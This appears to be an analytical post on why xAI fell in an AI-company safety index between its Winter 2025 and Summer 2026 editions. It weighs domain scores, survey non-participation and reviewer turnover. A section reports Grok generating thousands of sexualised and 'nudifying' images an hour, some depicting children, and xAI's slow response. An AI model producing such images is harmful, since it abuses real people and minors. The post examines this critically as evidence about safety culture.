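xAI's fourth place in the Winter 2025 edition was close to a tie, since it led Z.ai by only 0.05. The table shows what happened to the five companies that were then in the lower group.

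| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | No, then yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No both times |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Yes both times |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Yes, then no |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No both times |

The institute added Mistral to the set of companies, but this didn't affect xAI's rank because Mistral came last. Meta's improvement would have moved xAI down to fifth even if xAI had kept its score of 1.17.

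Survey participation doesn't fully explain the changes in the companies' results. Meta answered the survey this time and rose two places, while xAI didn't and fell three. But Alibaba Cloud also rose two places, and DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, although neither company answered either survey. With equal weights, not taking part directly lowers a company's score by about 0.07, which is about an eighth of the drop in xAI's score. The missing answers may have lowered xAI's score by more than that, because the survey also covers external testing and the use of models inside the company.

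The institute published exact domain scores for the Winter edition but only letter grades for the Summer edition. If it rounded scores down to get those letters, as its overall grades suggest, we can still estimate in which domains xAI lost its 0.52 points.

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Share of the 0.52-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.20 (C) | D | 0.15–0.20 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.20 (D) | F | 0.08–0.20 |
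| Safety frameworks | 1.50 (D+) | D | 0.03–0.08 |
| Risk assessment | 1.18 (D) | D- | 0.03–0.08 |
| Current harms | 0.57 (F) | F | At most 0.10 |
| Existential safety | 0.40 (F) | F | At most 0.07 |

The institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The best-known event at xAI between the two editions, Grok's mass production of sexualised images in January 2026, falls under the first. Any direct effect of the incident is therefore part of the effect of the new indicators, and a reader who added the two effects would count it twice. xAI's current-harms score was already 0.57, the lowest of any company, so even a fall to zero would have lowered its overall score by only about 0.10.

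If xAI had kept its old current-harms score and also gained the full 0.07 for answering the survey, it would have scored at most 0.81 and still come seventh, behind Alibaba Cloud at 0.87. The incident could have had a larger effect if it made reviewers harsher in other domains, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Two of the eight reviewers left after the Winter edition and one joined. If the two who left had given xAI 2.0 in that edition and the other six had given it an average of 0.9, the departures alone would have lowered its score from about 1.18 to 0.9 without anyone changing their mind. Outsiders don't know whether the two were unusually generous, but DeepSeek's grades suggest that the panel became stricter about governance. The institute found no published whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek in either edition, yet its governance grade fell from a D to an F, as did Z.ai's.

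Most of the governance evidence on xAI's grading sheet is older than the Winter edition. The Future of Life Institute scored xAI's whistleblowing policy from the company's earlier survey answers, and the Project Skippy leak dates from July 2025. The main new entry is SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026, which could affect xAI's culture but doesn't show that it has changed. The institute lists xAI among the companies that published and updated fuller safety frameworks, but xAI's grade for safety frameworks still fell. The institute gives no progress highlights for xAI on the index's website.

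### The Grok images as separate evidence

The Grok incident deserves more weight than its small effect on the score suggests. The Future of Life Institute cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X over one 24-hour period. Researchers separately estimated that it produced three million in under two weeks, or at least 8,900 an hour, and that about 23,000 of those depicted children. The two estimates may define the images differently, but both put the rate at thousands an hour. In March, three teenagers sued xAI, alleging that its image generator had used photos of them to make child sexual abuse material.

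xAI's replies are also informative. On 4 January the company warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. It announced technical measures on 15 January, 11 days later, and the separate Grok app could still make such images afterwards. If Grok had kept producing 6,700 images an hour between the two statements, it would have made almost 1.8 million more.

A careful company can release a feature with an unforeseen flaw, but it's much less likely to blame users first and leave the feature largely available while thousands of harmful images appear every hour. Even if engineers needed 11 days to build a filter that didn't block harmless pictures, xAI could presumably have switched off the editing of photos of real people in the meantime. The incident is therefore fairly strong evidence that xAI put this product's availability ahead of safety in January 2026, and this conclusion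 doesn't depend on the index's weights, survey or reviewers.

### Which conclusions about xAI's culture survive?

The change in rank itself should move a reader only a little. Suppose a reader thought there was a 30% chance that xAI's safety culture had worsened since the Winter edition. The probability of a fall of at least half a point might be 0.6 if the culture had worsened and 0.4 if it hadn't. The second figure is that high because DeepSeek fell just as far with no comparable incident on its sheet. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%.

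The index is better evidence of how xAI compares with other companies than of whether xAI is improving or getting worse. xAI scored at least 0.9 points below Google DeepMind in both editions, a gap much larger than the error in the hypothetical example about reviewers. Readers can be confident that xAI published much less evidence of good safety practices than the three leading companies.

xAI also became less willing to answer an outside assessor's questions. A company that faced a lawsuit and had just changed owners might have stayed silent on legal advice, but OpenAI and Google were also facing lawsuits and both answered. This counts slightly against xAI's openness, though one missed survey is a straw in the wind.

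The index doesn't support the claim that xAI's reporting culture became worse, because it contains almost no new evidence about how the company treats staff who raise concerns. The Grok incident might provide some if an investigator could establish whether anyone at xAI warned managers about the image feature before January, and what the managers did in response.
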